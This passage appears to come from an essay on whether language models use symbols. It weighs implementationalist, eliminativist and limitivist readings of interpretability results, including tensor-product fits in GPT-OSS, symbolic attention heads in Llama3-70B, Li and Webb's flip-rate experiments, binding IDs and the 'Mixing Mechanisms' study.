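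The 1.6 could also arise if the network records *cats* as exactly 1.0 and uses the same direction to store something else, such as a prediction about the next sentence, that happened to add 0.6. The symbol would then be exact, and the decoder would have failed to separate it from the other information. Averaging should help under either explanation.

It would be stronger evidence if cleaner activations made the language model itself more accurate. GPT-OSS had plenty of room to improve on syllogisms, with only 76% accuracy, but using the formula's activations changed its accuracy by no more than 2.36 points on any task. So imprecise symbols for the input are probably not the main reason it gets syllogisms wrong. The errors more likely come from what it does with those symbols.

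### Could the other two camps accept this?

An implementationalist could accept nearly all of it. The edits show that GPT-OSS's behavior depends on fillers and roles separately, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would require. The implementationalist can attribute the failed edits to the experimenters' choice of roles. If GPT-OSS uses a slightly different set of roles, edits based on the wrong set would sometimes fail even if every symbol inside the model were exact.

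McCoy and colleagues can't rule this out, because a good fit doesn't identify the roles a network uses. Roles that give positions from both ends include all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would also fit a network that uses only left-to-right roles. A good fit also doesn't show that the network multiplies anything, because the formula includes several other ways of combining fillers and roles as special cases and would fit them too. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the finished vectors have this structure, not that the network computes tensor products to produce them. They compare their work to describing a feather without explaining how it grows.

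Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine has a rule that responds to the form "P and Q". Nobody has shown that GPT-OSS applies such rules to its fillers and roles, so the implementationalist's case is incomplete. A critic could also ask whether a term in a sum is a part in the required sense. The vector (4, 3, 3, 1) is the sum of the vectors for *cats* as subject and *dogs* as object, but it is also the sum of (2, 2, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 1, −1), and of infinitely many other pairs. Only the first pair is useful for editing the sentence, which is a good reason to call its members parts. But this defines parts by their causal role, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind something more like ink on a tape.

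These results are harder for an eliminativist to explain. If the close fit were only a useful summary, it would give no reason to expect that subtracting one vector and adding another would move an adjective to a different noun. The eliminativist's best reply is that the tasks were chosen to suit symbols. McCoy and colleagues say that a simple program could do all of them perfectly, and that much of ordinary language can't be handled that way. An eliminativist can therefore accept that symbols explain how a model handles syllogisms and Python, but deny that they explain how it writes a letter of condolence.

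We would need to know more about the failures to choose between limitivism and implementationalism. If edits fail more often for some words than for others in the same role, the symbols depend on their contents, as limitivists expect. If all the failures disappear once someone finds better roles, implementationalism is right.

### Heads that handle variables

McCoy and colleagues describe what networks store but not how they process it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the processing in Llama3-70B. They gave it two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third, such as

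lamp fish lamp, cup tree cup, sand door ___

In ABA problems, the third word repeats the first, so the answer here is *sand*. In ABB problems, the third word repeats the second. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on having seen them together. It got 95% of these problems right.

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do the work in turn:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the second *lamp* find the word it matches and pass on that word's position in the example, without its identity. This marks the second *lamp* as an A.
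2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt look back at the last word of each example, find A both times, and predict another A.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that is A in the unfinished example and output *sand*.

To locate the first two kinds, they pasted in activations from a cleverly chosen second prompt:

fish lamp lamp, tree cup cup, door sand ___

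This is an ABB problem, and its answer is also *sand*. The last word of each example is the same in both prompts, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. If a head's activations contain a word, pasting them into the first prompt should leave the answer at *sand*. If they contain the variable B, the answer should change to *door*, which is wrong for both prompts. The search for a carry needed this kind of source.

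A fairly small set of heads had the predicted effect, in the expected layers and positions, and attended to the expected words. When Yang and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had the same result only after they had removed almost all of the heads.

The strength of the pasting result is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far it moved the model's preference from the old answer toward the predicted one, averaged over 20 prompts. If *sand* led *door* by 5 points before pasting and by 1 point afterwards, the head would score 4 on that prompt even though the answer hadn't changed. An interchange accuracy would instead measure how often pasting produced the predicted answer. The paper calls the heads sufficient because changing their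 outputs shifts the model's answers as predicted, which is weaker than showing that they could do the task alone.

Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. Outputs from the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but also somewhat similar when the word was the same. The model therefore represents A slightly differently when it stands for *lamp* than when it stands for *cup*. They conclude that the model probably carries out an approximate version of the three steps, and suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason differently about different subject matter. Limitivists expect this dependence on content, though nobody has yet linked particular mistakes to the traces of the words in these outputs.

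### The same variable by other means

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task with one complete example. (Taylor Webb also worked on the Llama study.) The models developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. They seem to store the two words of the unfinished example in separate sets of directions and rotate these, depending on the rule, until the right word is in position for output. The evidence for the rotation comes from observing activations across layers, not from intervening on it.

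To test for the variable itself, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. They subtracted one average and added the other, then counted how often the model switched to the answer for the opposite rule. This flip rate rose with the variety of the training data, from near zero with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000 or more.

The models with few examples failed on new problems anyway, but others did well without the variable. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words reached 95% accuracy with a flip rate of only 5%. Training them on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate to 95%. In another experiment, Li and Webb made some words appear only as A and others only as B during training. When every word was restricted this way, the models still solved familiar kinds of problems, but the flip rate dropped to nearly zero. Small-vocabulary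 models trained this way failed when the words exchanged roles. They had learned which words tend to be answers, and "complete the pattern" described their outputs only when the test resembled the training data.

Li and Webb then removed attention altogether. A plain network of layered units, given all the words at once, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. This network has no attention heads, so it can't contain symbol abstraction heads. A high flip rate is therefore good evidence that a network has a state for the rule and uses it, but not evidence for any particular way of computing or applying that state. Li and Webb say they don't yet know how the plain network does it.

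### Who has what

The binding problem also arises in language models when a text describes several people. If a model reads "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall" and is asked about Bob, it should answer "tall". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found evidence that models keep track of such pairs by adding an abstract label, called a binding ID, to the activations of both members of a pair. Alice and *friendly* get one label, and Bob and *tall* get another. To answer the question, the model finds the attribute with the same label as Bob.

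Adding labels is enough here because each word has its own activations. If the model added everything into a single vector, it would lose track of which label went with which word, and it would need something like multiplication to preserve the pairings.

Li and Webb also found signs of binding IDs in their small networks, with and without attention. Varied training data again helped. Swapping the IDs changed the answer as predicted 100% of the time when any word could be a name or an attribute, but only 44% when each word had a fixed role in training.

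Other researchers described a similar mechanism in which the model retrieves an entity by the position of its group (first pair, second pair and so on). In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger point out that the evidence for this mechanism gets weaker as the number of groups grows. They propose that models combine it with two others. The lexical mechanism locates the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer and leads back to it.

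A language model needs something like the reflexive mechanism because it processes text in one direction. Suppose a text says that Bob loves jam and then asks who loves jam. The model processes *Bob* before it reaches *jam*, so the activations at *Bob* can't encode that he belongs with jam. The model can instead use a pointer to Bob to find the answer.

*Mixing Mechanisms* expresses each mechanism as a causal model with a single intermediate variable, so a well-chosen swap can tell them apart. Suppose the base text says that Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Cal loves tea and Dee loves rice, and asks what Ann loves. In the source text, the second pair is Cal and rice, and the question is about Cal. After the swap:

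| If the swapped state contains | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| the position "second pair" | jam |
| the name *Cal* | tea |
| a pointer to *rice* | rice |
| nothing the model uses | pie |

On ordinary questions, all three mechanisms give the same answer, so "find Ann's pair and read off the food" summarizes them equally well. But it is incomplete as a mechanistic claim because it doesn't say what the model uses to find the pair. If a model uses several mechanisms, a researcher who tests for only one will find that it accounts for some swaps and not others, and might mistake the effects of a second mechanism for noise. A second mechanism could also explain some of the failed edits in GPT-OSS. An implementationalist can accept a symbol system with three ways to look something up. But if the three compete and the model gives the answer with the strongest combined support, the process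 looks more like Smolensky's soft constraints, even if each mechanism uses something as symbolic as a pointer.
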